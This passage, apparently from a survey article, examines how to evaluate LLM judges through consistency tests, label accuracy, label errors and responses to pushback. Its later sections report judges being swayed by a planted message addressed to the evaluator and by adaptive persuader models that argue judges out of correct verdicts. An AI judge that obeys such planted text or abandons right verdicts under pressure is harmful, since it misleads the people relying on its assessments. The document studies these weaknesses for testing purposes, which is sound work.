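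Dividing the excess by 2CR − 1 would recover *q* under independence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* doesn't make this correction, because independence is doubtful and the division would magnify sampling error for the noisiest judges. The correction would also make little difference for most judges in the study, but for those that repeat only about 91% of their verdicts, the uncorrected excess is about 18% too low.

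The averages in Casu and colleagues' paper show that the choice can matter. DiffusionGemma had the highest average robustness of their six judges, at 87.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 74.2%. But DiffusionGemma repeated 96.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 80.7%. Subtracting robustness from these repetition rates gives an average excess of 9.0 points for DiffusionGemma and 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes DiffusionGemma look more biased. Dividing the excess by 2CR − 1 reverses the order again, giving roughly 9.6 and 10.6 points. The standard errors on the underlying rates are as high as 0.9 points, so we can't tell from these data which judge the edits affect more. However, most of the gap in robustness comes from repetition noise.

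The excess can also be too large if the provider caches responses, storing a verdict and returning it when the same prompt arrives again. The repeated prompt might then get the stored verdict, while the edited prompt gets a fresh one. CR would be too high, and the excess would include ordinary noise. Norman and colleagues turned caching off for their repeated runs. Ayyagari did not, and notes that the true flip rates may be higher than the measured ones.

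The excess is the right figure for deciding whether an edit caused flips, but not for deciding whether to trust the judge. Chance flips also involve wrong verdicts, so they count toward the minimum error rate, which is half the flip rate. Solar Decide, one of the typed decision models, showed bias in the fewest tests, but about one in ten of its verdicts changed on repetition. This made it hard to tell whether it was biased in seven other tests, and it is a good reason not to use the model even if it is unbiased in them.

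### Which verdicts flip

Typed decision models report a probability for their choice, so the study could check whether close calls flip more often. It measured the margin, the distance between that probability and 50%. In most tests, 30% of verdicts flipped if the model had given its choice a probability below 60%, compared with 3% if the probability was above 90%. Each additional 10 points of margin roughly halved the odds of a flip. The exceptions were emotional rewrites and citations added to the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts, so a tester who rechecks only the close calls would miss many of those flips.

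The odds of a verdict flipping were 1.54 times as high if it was right before the edit as if it was wrong. Dutta and colleagues found the opposite when compressing models, but they attribute it to wrong answers being closer calls, and this comparison holds the margin constant. The study attributes most of the difference between right and wrong verdicts to its own design. If an edit makes judges less likely to choose an answer and the tester applies it to the better answer, it may flip a right verdict but tends to reinforce a wrong one. The same is true if an edit makes judges more likely to choose an answer and the tester applies it to the worse one. Most of the edits were of these two kinds, so they could mainly flip verdicts that were right.

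The result of a consistency test depends on which answer the tester edits. CALM pads only the worse answer, on the assumption that judges favour length. In this test the median 2026 judge kept 98% of its verdicts and appears almost immune to padding, but the median fell to 86% when the study padded the better answer instead. The newer judges tend to mark down padded answers, which CALM's version of the test could hardly detect because most judges had already rejected the worse answer before it was padded.

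The flip rate also doesn't show whether an edit made the verdicts better or worse. When the study added invented citations to the worse answer, the median typed decision model changed 16% of its verdicts, and accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When it added them to the better answer, the median model changed 26%, and accuracy fell to 41%. In both cases the verdicts shifted away from the answer with the citations, so accuracy rose in the first case only because that answer happened to be the worse one.

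An edit may change an evaluator's probability without changing its verdict. For edits involving citations, position, claimed majorities or emotional tone, the median typed model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts. These shifts matter a good deal to someone who uses the probability as a training signal, but not to someone who uses only the verdicts.

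### Repeatable but biased judges

Qwen 3 8B was not the only judge that Norman and colleagues found to be repeatable but biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero. For 16 of the judges, they measured both test-retest reliability, over three to five runs, and position bias, which is how far the first-listed answer's share of wins was from one half.

Two of the 16 judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen had a reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking position bias before describing any judge that scores above 0.95 as reliable.

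Swapping the answers reveals this bias without labels and, in principle, sets a minimum for the judge's error rate. If a judge always picks a winner, a position bias of *b* means that at least 2*b* of its verdicts flip after a swap, so its mean error rate must be at least *b*. The published figures do not quite fit this relation. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias of 0.057, which would imply a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but its measured flip rate was 7.7%. Ties or differences between the two sets of runs could explain the mismatch. Either way, converting Qwen's 0.192 into an error rate would be unsafe.

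What a consistency test misses depends on which edits the tester tries, and even two tests of the same bias can disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges, with a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found an excess of 10 to 19 points in all five 2026 judges when it padded the better answer. The two studies used different judges and different methods. Norman and colleagues used the natural differences in length between existing answers, where longer answers often contain more information. Padding adds length without adding information, and judges may react to one kind of length difference and not the other.

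Consistency scores also depend on the items. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate after a swap of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Ye and colleagues similarly found more flips when the answers were close in quality. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same items.

### Scale and control

The main practical advantage of comparing an evaluator with itself is a larger sample. Casu and colleagues collected 75,766 verdicts to measure precision and robustness, but they had human ratings for only 120 pairs of answers. As a result, their standard errors were below 0.01 for the two consistency measures and between 0.04 and 0.06 for accuracy. The requests are also cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a full set of 15,195 requests cost $111 for the most expensive judge and 26 cents for the cheapest. Another reason to avoid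 human raters, according to Ye and colleagues, is that their judgments are subjective and hard to reproduce. The same method also works for tasks that nobody has labeled, and some benchmarks use it to rank judges without labels.

The other advantage of a consistency test is that it is a controlled experiment. The two prompts differ only in the edit, so if the verdict flips more often than it does when the same prompt is repeated, the edit is the likely cause. Accuracy on ordinary data can show that a judge is often wrong, but it doesn't usually show why.

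The tester can narrow down the cause by varying the edit. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median typed decision model kept 87% of its verdicts when a note claimed that 60% of people preferred the worse answer, and 80% when the note claimed 90%. The models were therefore responding to the size of the claimed majority, not just to the presence of a note. By contrast, notes saying that an assistant was, for example, female or a refugee changed some verdicts, but a note saying that it was a software engineer changed just as many. Without the software engineer note as a control, the tester might have reported a bias against particular groups when the models were only reacting to an extra sentence.

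Some consistency tests still need labels. Swapping two answers requires none, but adding a citation to the worse answer requires knowing which one is worse. Applying the edit to each answer in turn removes this need and catches biases in both directions, but it takes twice as many evaluations.

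## Measuring verdicts against independent labels

A tester needs labels to count the wrong verdicts that don't flip. Li and colleagues reported both consistency and strict accuracy for the same seven judges on the same pairs of answers, which allows a direct comparison of the two targets.

The four kinds of planted error are equally common in the 2,092 pairs. GPT-4o made two further versions of each pair. In one, it rewrote both answers in a more formal style, keeping them within 20% of their original length. In the other, it padded only the flawed answer. Each judge evaluated all three versions with the answers in both orders, giving about 12,500 verdicts per judge.

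Li and colleagues' main scores count a case as a success only when both verdicts are right, because a verdict can stay the same and still be wrong. In an appendix, they also report how often the verdict stayed the same, whether or not it was right.

### Consistent but wrong

The table shows the results when the two answers swapped places. The first two columns of figures come from the study. The rest are calculated from them with the earlier formulas for stable errors and mean error.

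| Judge | Consistency | Strict accuracy | Stable errors | Minimum mean error, from flips alone | Mean error, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 20.8% |
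| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% | 9.6% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o-mini flipped on 19.1% of pairs, so its mean error had to be at least 9.6%, whatever the labels were. According to the labels, it was wrong both times on another 19.9% of pairs, which brings its mean error to about 29.5%, three times the minimum. About a quarter of its consistent verdicts were wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

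Consistency and strict accuracy rank the judges in the same order here, except that consistency ties Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Consistency is a less reliable measure of how far apart the judges are. GPT-4o was 4.3 points more consistent than Llama 3.3 70B, but its mean error was slightly higher.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight other judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes many deliberately deceptive answers. The correlation between accuracy and the flip rate after a swap was −0.957. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped on 32% of pairs, which proves a mean error of at least 16%, but its accuracy was 46.3%. As in Ok and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, flip rates were a good guide to which models were more accurate, but they greatly understated how often the weakest judge was wrong.

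Li and colleagues' swap figures combine all three versions of each pair, so a third of the comparisons include a padded wrong answer. On the plain pairs, GPT-4o-mini was right about 86% of the time, so its stable errors there can't exceed about 14%. Its stable error rate on the other versions must therefore be higher than the combined 19.9%, and padding is the likely reason. If a judge prefers the longer answer wherever it appears, swapping the order won't reveal the preference.

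The padding test did reveal the error, because GPT-4o-mini changed 41.4% of its verdicts when the flawed answer was made longer. A wrong verdict can stay the same under one kind of edit and flip under another, so a tester can find more errors without labels by trying several kinds. Some errors, such as accepting a fabricated fact, may still go undetected under all of them.

### A tie in consistency

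When Li and colleagues restyled both answers, GPT-4o was slightly more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95.5% against 95.1%) but was right both times less often (90.3% against 93.7%). A tester who chose by consistency would have picked GPT-4o, even though it gave the same wrong verdict both times more than three times as often.

However, GPT-4o's lead in consistency is only about eight pairs out of 2,092, which could be due to chance. If we treat the two judges' results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.7 points, while the interval for Claude's 3.4-point lead in strict accuracy runs from about 1.8 to 5.0. Consistency therefore failed to separate the two judges even though one was clearly better, but these results don't show that it favoured the worse one.

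Strict accuracy can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0% on the restyling test, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benchmark lists the correct answer first, and the test appears to use only that order, which helps any judge that favours the first answer. Claude was right about 95% of the time across both orders of the plain pairs, and Llama about 92%.

### What strict accuracy leaves out

A low strict accuracy doesn't show whether the judge can't identify the better answer or identifies it and then changes its verdict after the edit. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.0% in the swap test, where the answers changed places, and 51.0% in the padding test, where the flawed answer was longer. In the swap test, about half of its failures were stable errors and half were flips. In the padding test, 7.6% of all items were stable errors and 41.4% were flips. Asking for a verdict in both orders would expose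 the flips in the swap test, but only a more capable judge, or one less biased toward length, would fix the stable errors.

Strict accuracy also partly measures general ability, even when a paper calls it robustness. Li and colleagues' ranking of the seven judges by "position robustness" correlates at 0.93 with their ranking by ability to spot fabricated facts.

The name "position robustness" is especially misleading for the results on JudgeBench-Pro, a harder benchmark related to JudgeBench, with text added to bias the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's position robustness was 66.4% on JudgeBench and only 15.6% on JudgeBench-Pro. Its accuracy on JudgeBench-Pro, averaged over both orders, was also very low, at about 30% on knowledge questions and 24% on reasoning questions. The lower position robustness therefore does not by itself show that the added text made the model far more sensitive to order.

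Mean accuracy equals strict accuracy plus half the flip rate, so we can estimate the flip rate from these figures. If the two categories are typical of the whole set, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 16% to 28% of pairs and was wrong in both orders on 56% to 68%. The added text mostly caused stable errors. A swap test without labels would have measured the judge's consistency as 72% to 84%.

Labels can show which way a judge errs, while strict accuracy and consistency do not. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A common reliability statistic that needs no reference labels was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the error-free labels (0.523), so it did not reveal this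 leniency.

Scoring each verdict against a label can also make a judge look less useful than it is for ranking systems. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of marking nine models' answers to trivia questions. A program that looked for the reference answer in each response had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 with human markers, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo. Yet the program's ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, because its errors affected the models similarly.

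### When labels are wrong at random

Errors in the labels affect the two targets differently. Suppose the verdict has two options, the labels are wrong on a random share *e* of items, and each item keeps the same label after the edit. A right verdict then matches the label with probability 1 − *e*, and a wrong verdict matches it with probability *e*. If the judge's true accuracy is *A*:

measured accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A*

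The first *e* is the same before and after the edit, so it disappears when we subtract one accuracy from the other:

measured accuracy drop = (1 − 2*e*) × true accuracy drop

If 5% of labels are wrong, a 10-point drop in accuracy looks like 9 points, and if 14% are wrong, it looks like 7.2. The flip rate stays the same because it doesn't use the labels.

Label errors also turn some items that the judge got right both times into apparent stable errors, and the reverse. With *a* as strict accuracy and *d* as the share of stable errors:

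measured strict accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ed*

measured stable errors = (1 − *e*)*d* + *ea*

Label errors distort the results of the best judges most. If we take the swap figures as true and then make 5% of the labels wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stable errors rise from 1.6% to 6.3%, and three-quarters of these are mistakes in the labels. GPT-4o-mini's stable errors rise only from 19.9% to 22.0%.

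A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses similar algebra to correct the scores that an imperfect judge gives to other models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) extends the correction to imperfect human labels, but it works only if the human error rates are known and the human errors are independent of the judge's.

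Such corrections can fail badly when the error rates come from different items. Li and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates on their full benchmark and used them to correct its accuracy. Thirty of the 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, and one was 174%. They attribute this to applying error rates from the full benchmark to easier subsets of it.

### How common label errors are

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. It flagged an item if more capable models were more likely to disagree with its label. It flagged about 5% of items overall, but 14 of 97 knowledge questions in JudgeBench and 112 of 349 items in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. GPT-5.4 reviewed the labels and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or lacking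 a clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Biases that GPT-5.4 shares with the other models could inflate the 81% figure.

A planted error can produce a bad label, as some RM-Bench items show. The benchmark pairs a short correct answer with a longer, more detailed one that contains an error. If the error is small, a reader might reasonably prefer the longer answer, but the benchmark still labels it worse.

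Auditors also disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had models from three companies check suspicious labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 labels as wrong. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The study attributes most of the disagreement to how readily each model called a label wrong.

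### Labels that share the judge's bias

Real label errors are rarely random. If the people or models that wrote the labels make the same mistakes as the judge, the errors the judge makes consistently will look correct.

For example, suppose a judge is wrong on 8% of pairs and the tester takes labels from another model that is also wrong on 8%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.6% of pairs and they disagree on 14.7%, so the judge's measured error rate is almost twice its true rate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% and they disagree on 6.5%, so the measured rate is lower than the true rate.

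The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight one was only about 0.07. A strong model from another company is therefore a poor source of independent labels, although a tester might choose it for its accuracy.

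In the extreme case, the labels copy the judge's clean verdicts. The judge's clean accuracy then appears to be 100%, so strict accuracy equals consistency, and the labels add no information beyond a consistency test.

Human labels can come close to this if the annotators see a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked people to tag quotes from community conversations by theme. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against labels from people who worked without help. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that expert annotators are also susceptible. Their agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

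The tasks were subjective, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. But the experiments show that a label isn't independent just because a person approved it.

Errors in the labels distort a comparison of judges most when only one judge shares them. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests' accuracies was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

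Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model with a high score on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have learned these labels from overlapping training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Either way, the bad labels would raise its measured accuracy relative to other models but would not directly improve its flip rate.

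### Labels that an edit makes out of date

Editing texts can make a correct label wrong, especially if the label records a human preference. Li and colleagues therefore restyled and padded only one existing benchmark, JudgeBench, where the labels are objective and the two responses in each pair come from the same model.

Suppose an edit reverses the correct verdict on 5% of pairs, but the tester keeps the old labels. A perfect judge would change its verdict on those pairs, so its measured flip rate would be 5% and its measured accuracy would fall by 5 percentage points. The tester can check whether the old labels still apply by having people label the edited versions, as Eiras and colleagues did for restyled responses.

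### How far to trust the planted errors

The labels in Li and colleagues' own benchmark depend on GPT-4o having made the flawed answers worse, but not too obviously. About a fifth of the flawed answers never met the subtlety target. One of the researchers reviewed all 431 and confirmed that each contained the intended error. Excluding these pairs changed no judge's score by more than 2.4 points.

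But a flawed answer may still be the better one overall, and the results for missing qualifications suggest that it sometimes was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 97% of the plain pairs with a fabricated fact but only 86% of those with a missing qualification. GPT-4o-mini was right on 67% of the first kind and 95% of the second. The seven judges' rankings on these two kinds of error had a correlation of −0.86.

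Li and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can be worse at noticing omissions. That may be true, but some of the labels may also be wrong, because some of the missing qualifications may not have mattered. Land and Bikel use more capable models' tendency to reject a label to find wrong labels. They caution that capable models can also converge on a plausible wrong answer, so only a human review of the pairs could show whether the labels are right. If some are wrong, Claude's lead over GPT-4o-mini is probably larger than the study shows, since missing qualifications account for about three-quarters of Claude's errors on plain pairs.

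The padded pairs have a similar weakness, because quality control on the new versions covered only length, not meaning. Padding might have made some flawed answers more helpful, or even restored a missing qualification, so some of the flips in the padding test could be reasonable.

The judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the errors. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions. GPT-4o rated these errors about as subtle as its own, but every judge scored lower on them. Strict accuracy after a swap fell by 32.0 points for GPT-4o, 30.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets. The study is therefore better evidence of which judges are stronger than of how many stable errors a judge will make elsewhere.

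The least reliable numbers come from a "hard" subset of 245 pairs, because Li and colleagues chose pairs that at least one of the seven judges being tested had got wrong. Fabricated facts make up 62% of this subset but only 25% of the full benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini misses them more often than any other kind of error. In the swap test on this subset, GPT-4o-mini's strict accuracy was 14.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 86.0%.

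Selecting test items that models get wrong can also select items with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images for testing image classifiers. For each of the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images that the audit flagged as mislabeled.

Li and colleagues recognised the circularity and built a second hard subset without using the judges' mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each correct answer and some true statements to each flawed one, which produced 139 usable pairs. GPT-4o-mini's strict accuracy after a swap was 38.8% on these pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 71.2%. The gap fell from 71 points to 32, though the changes to both answers may also have made it less clear which was better. The comparison of consistency with strict accuracy uses the full benchmark, so how they selected the hard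 pairs doesn't affect it.

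## When a changed verdict is the correct response

A consistency test counts every changed verdict as a failure. But a judge should change its verdict if an edit changes which verdict is correct or gives the judge a good reason to reconsider. If the judge was wrong before the edit, a changed verdict may be an improvement, whatever caused it.

### Edits that change the correct verdict

A label-changing edit alters the input so that a different verdict is correct. In paired testing, the tester gives a judge both label-preserving and label-changing edits, and expects its verdict to change only after the label-changing ones. A judge that never changes its verdict passes every label-preserving test and fails every label-changing one, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit does the reverse.

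Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the edit reverses the correct one. A judge that keeps its verdict is wrong on one of the two versions, while a judge that changes it is either right on both or wrong on both. The mean error rate across the two versions is therefore at least half the share of unchanged verdicts, just as it is at least half the flip rate for label-preserving edits.

Label-changing edits also expose some of the stable errors that label-preserving edits miss. Suppose a judge approves 90 degrees, the wrong answer to the earlier geometry question, whatever the layout. If the tester changes the answer to the correct 76 and the judge approves that too, it has failed to distinguish them. The error stays hidden only if the judge rejects 76, for instance because it solved the problem itself and got 90.

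Research on image classifiers has shown that a model can be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small edits to images that changed the correct label, as judged by human labelers. Classifiers hardened against small changes kept their old answers, a failure called excessive invariance.

The Judge Reliability Harness, a testing library from Dev and colleagues, includes a "label flip" test alongside its formatting, paraphrase and length tests. A language model rewrites a response so that it deserves the opposite verdict but keeps its topic and structure. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens national security and public safety, four judges gave the expected verdict on an average of 50% of these rewrites, compared with 72.5% to 82.5% after three kinds of formatting change.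 On HarmBench, another safety benchmark, they did slightly better on label flips (63%) than on formatting changes (50% to 62%). The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Each FORTRESS test had only ten responses, so a single verdict moves a judge's score by ten percentage points.

These scores do not depend on the clean verdict, so a judge that was wrong about the original response can pass a label-flip item without changing its verdict.

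Dev and colleagues also edited 32 transcripts of AI agents at work, adding violations of the grading criteria to 16 and making the other 16 comply. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and accepted 15 of the 16 compliant transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but accepted only 12 compliant transcripts. Both models were right on 26 of the 32 transcripts, so overall accuracy does not show that Claude Opus was too lenient and Gemini too strict.

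### Stable judges that miss degraded answers

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) describes a tool that developers can use to test how a judge responds to both kinds of edit. Each edit comes with an expected result, either the same verdict or a worse one. Some of the degrading edits change the response, for instance by adding an unsupported claim. Another adds to the question a requirement that the response doesn't meet, so the same response now deserves a lower score. The tester doesn't need to know what score the original deserved, only that the edit should lower it.

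The table shows results for edits by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. On MT-Bench, the judge scores a conversation from 1 to 10. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it decides whether a solution is correct.

| Benchmark | Judge | Accuracy | Flips on repetition | Flips after label-preserving edits | Degraded answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.0% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 62.9% |
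| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% | 5.3% | 11.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 47.4% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41.1% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 10.0% |

On MT-Bench, ranking the judges by how rarely they flip after label-preserving edits puts them in exactly the wrong order. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, flipped least, but it was the least accurate and missed more than half of the degraded answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped most, but it was the most accurate and caught the most degraded answers.

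On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna scores almost perfectly on accuracy and stability, but it detected only 41.1% of the degraded solutions. Some of these misses may not be errors. The tool's degrading edits include breaking a formatting rule and removing the last part of a response, and a judge asked only whether a solution is correct could reasonably pass some of the edited solutions. A second model checks that each edit introduces the intended flaw, but that flaw doesn't always change the correct verdict.

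The detection rate also depends on which model writes the edits. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote them instead of Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate on GSM8K rose to 54.9%. Across all the judges, switching the writer changed the detection rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but the rate of verdict flips after label-preserving edits by only 0.5.

The two rates may also use different thresholds. In Hassell and colleagues' example audit of MT-Bench, a one-point change in score doesn't count as a flip, but any decrease counts as a detection. A judge whose scores vary by a point between runs would therefore detect some degraded answers by luck.

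### Degrading one answer in a pair

The tool doesn't use degrading edits to test judges that compare two answers, because the correct verdict may stay the same. If the judge had already rejected the answer, making it worse gives the judge no reason to change its verdict. If the answer was much better than the other one, it may still be better after the edit.

CALM's fallacy test inserts faulty reasoning into the better answer, on the assumption that this makes it the worse one. Casu and colleagues therefore score this test by the share of verdicts that change, the opposite of how they score CALM's other tests.

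*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) shows why a high score on the fallacy test isn't enough to establish that a judge detects faulty logic. GPT-5.6 without reasoning turned against the answer with the fallacy 89% of the time, and Kev-4B, a small typed decision model, did so 97% of the time. But when the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone instead, GPT-5.6 changed 79% to 91% of its verdicts and Kev-4B changed 60% to 93%. The results barely changed when Subramanian kept only the emotional rewrites that two stronger judges both considered unchanged in substance. Some of the apparent fallacy detection may therefore be a reaction to the rewriting rather than to the faulty logic.

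### Noise that should lower accuracy

Testers can also check, without relabeling each item, whether an evaluator changes its verdicts too rarely. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs and checked whether accuracy fell, as it should when the evidence for the right answer disappears. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classified rows of numerical data after seeing 20 labeled examples, and its accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 tasks. Its accuracy did fall on all four text classification tasks, where the noise was typing errors and missing words.

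Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorised associations in the tasks where noise made no difference. The model's accuracy without noise also tended to be lower on these tasks, so on some of them there may have been little accuracy for noise to reduce.

### Wrong verdicts that become right

Even a label-preserving edit can turn a wrong verdict into a right one. These items are in *c*, and the flip rate adds them to the items in *b*, where the edit turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

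Subramanian found a large effect of this kind in a test of text planted to sway a judge. He took 150 pairs of responses from JudgeBench and 150 from LLMBar, and added to the wrong response in each pair a short message that addressed the evaluator directly and vouched for the response. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading inside the responses.

Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%. Subramanian's explanation is that the judge treated the message as evidence against the response. Only 2.3% of its right verdicts became wrong. If these figures all cover the same items, the four outcomes are approximately:

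| | Right with the message | Wrong with the message |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 72.9% | 1.7% |
| **Wrong without it** | 15.2% | 10.2% |

Haiku changed about 17% of its verdicts, and nine in ten of these changes were corrections. A consistency test would score it at 83% and count every correction as a failure. Subramanian's main measure, the share of right verdicts that became wrong, correctly shows that the message rarely led Haiku into error, but it leaves out the corrections.

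The same message made other judges change correct verdicts to wrong ones. This happened to 77.3% of the correct verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small conventional judge, and 23.3% of those from Jev 1.14, a typed decision model. Jev's accuracy without the message was above 80% on both benchmarks, so roughly a fifth of all its verdicts must have changed from right to wrong. Its flip rate may therefore have been close to Haiku's, although the message made Haiku more accurate and probably made Jev less accurate.

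Haiku's gain doesn't show that the message helped it judge the content. The message was always on the wrong response, so a judge that penalized the response for it could only become more accurate. If the message had been on the right response, the same penalty would probably have lowered accuracy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found both effects with invented citations.

The suspicion could still be useful in practice. If bad responses are more likely than good ones to contain such messages, a judge that penalises the messages will be right more often. But a tester can't learn whether this is true from an experiment that adds the message to every wrong response and no right ones. The same question arises for safety judges, since some also became more accurate after an edit.

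### Pushback as a reason to reconsider

An objection to a verdict can be a good reason to change it. Ideally, a judge would change its verdict when the objection is correct and keep it otherwise.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how nine models respond to objections on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response is safe or whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Each task used either two possible verdicts or a five-point scale, where a change of at least two points usually counted as a flip. After each verdict, the study challenged the judge for up to ten turns. The mildest challenge was to ask whether the judge was sure. Others were to present an argument for the opposite verdict, attribute one to an expert, or claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the strongest test, another model read the conversation and wrote each objection in response to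 the judge's last reply.

In the study's headline result, judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under fixed pushback and 62% to 91% against the adaptive persuader. The study presents these as ranges for every model, but they match the ranges across tasks after averaging over the nine models. The first range fits only one fixed challenge, the claim about three reviewers, on tasks with two possible verdicts. Other fixed challenges often had less effect, and a plain counterargument changed as few as 2% of verdicts on one five-point task.

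The second range counts an item as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded, which raises the rate just as testing several edits per item does. In individual conversations, the adaptive persuader had changed about half of the verdicts by the tenth turn.

These rates are still far above the noise. Repeating the prompt, adding a random string to it or reordering the arguments changed only 2% to 9% of the judges' verdicts on average. Stability under these small changes didn't predict resistance to pushback. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine judges, at 2%, but the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure, at 44%.

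The study also used mostly borderline items. On a more typical sample from one safety dataset, fixed pushback changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The adaptive persuader changed about 70% of verdicts in both samples.

### Whether the pushback helped

*Jagged Judges* calls a flip "corrective" if it moves the verdict towards the label and "corrupting" if it moves the verdict away. Five of the six datasets have labels. Under fixed pushback, 56% to 63% of flips were corrupting, depending on the type of challenge, and the adaptive persuader raised the share to 70%.

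The study concludes that successful pressure almost always lowers accuracy. It tested 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of challenge, and found significantly more corrective than corrupting flips in only three, all on the five-point scale. On WildGuard, a safety dataset, 61% of flips were corrective after a counterargument and 57% after an expert's opinion. On ToxiGen, a toxic-language dataset, 58% were corrective after the claim about three reviewers.

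"Almost always" is a little too strong, because the lack of a significant improvement in the other 57 combinations doesn't prove that accuracy fell in each one. The overall shares do show the pushback did more harm than good, but about two in five of the flips under fixed pushback were corrections, and a flip rate would count those as failures too.

The corrupting share doesn't by itself show that judges are bad at telling good objections from bad ones. A judge that is usually right has more right verdicts to lose, so most of its flips will be corrupting even if the objections affect right and wrong verdicts equally. Let *A* be accuracy before the pushback and *s* the corrupting share of flips. With two possible verdicts:

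flip rate of wrong verdicts / flip rate of right verdicts = *A*(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *A*)*s*)

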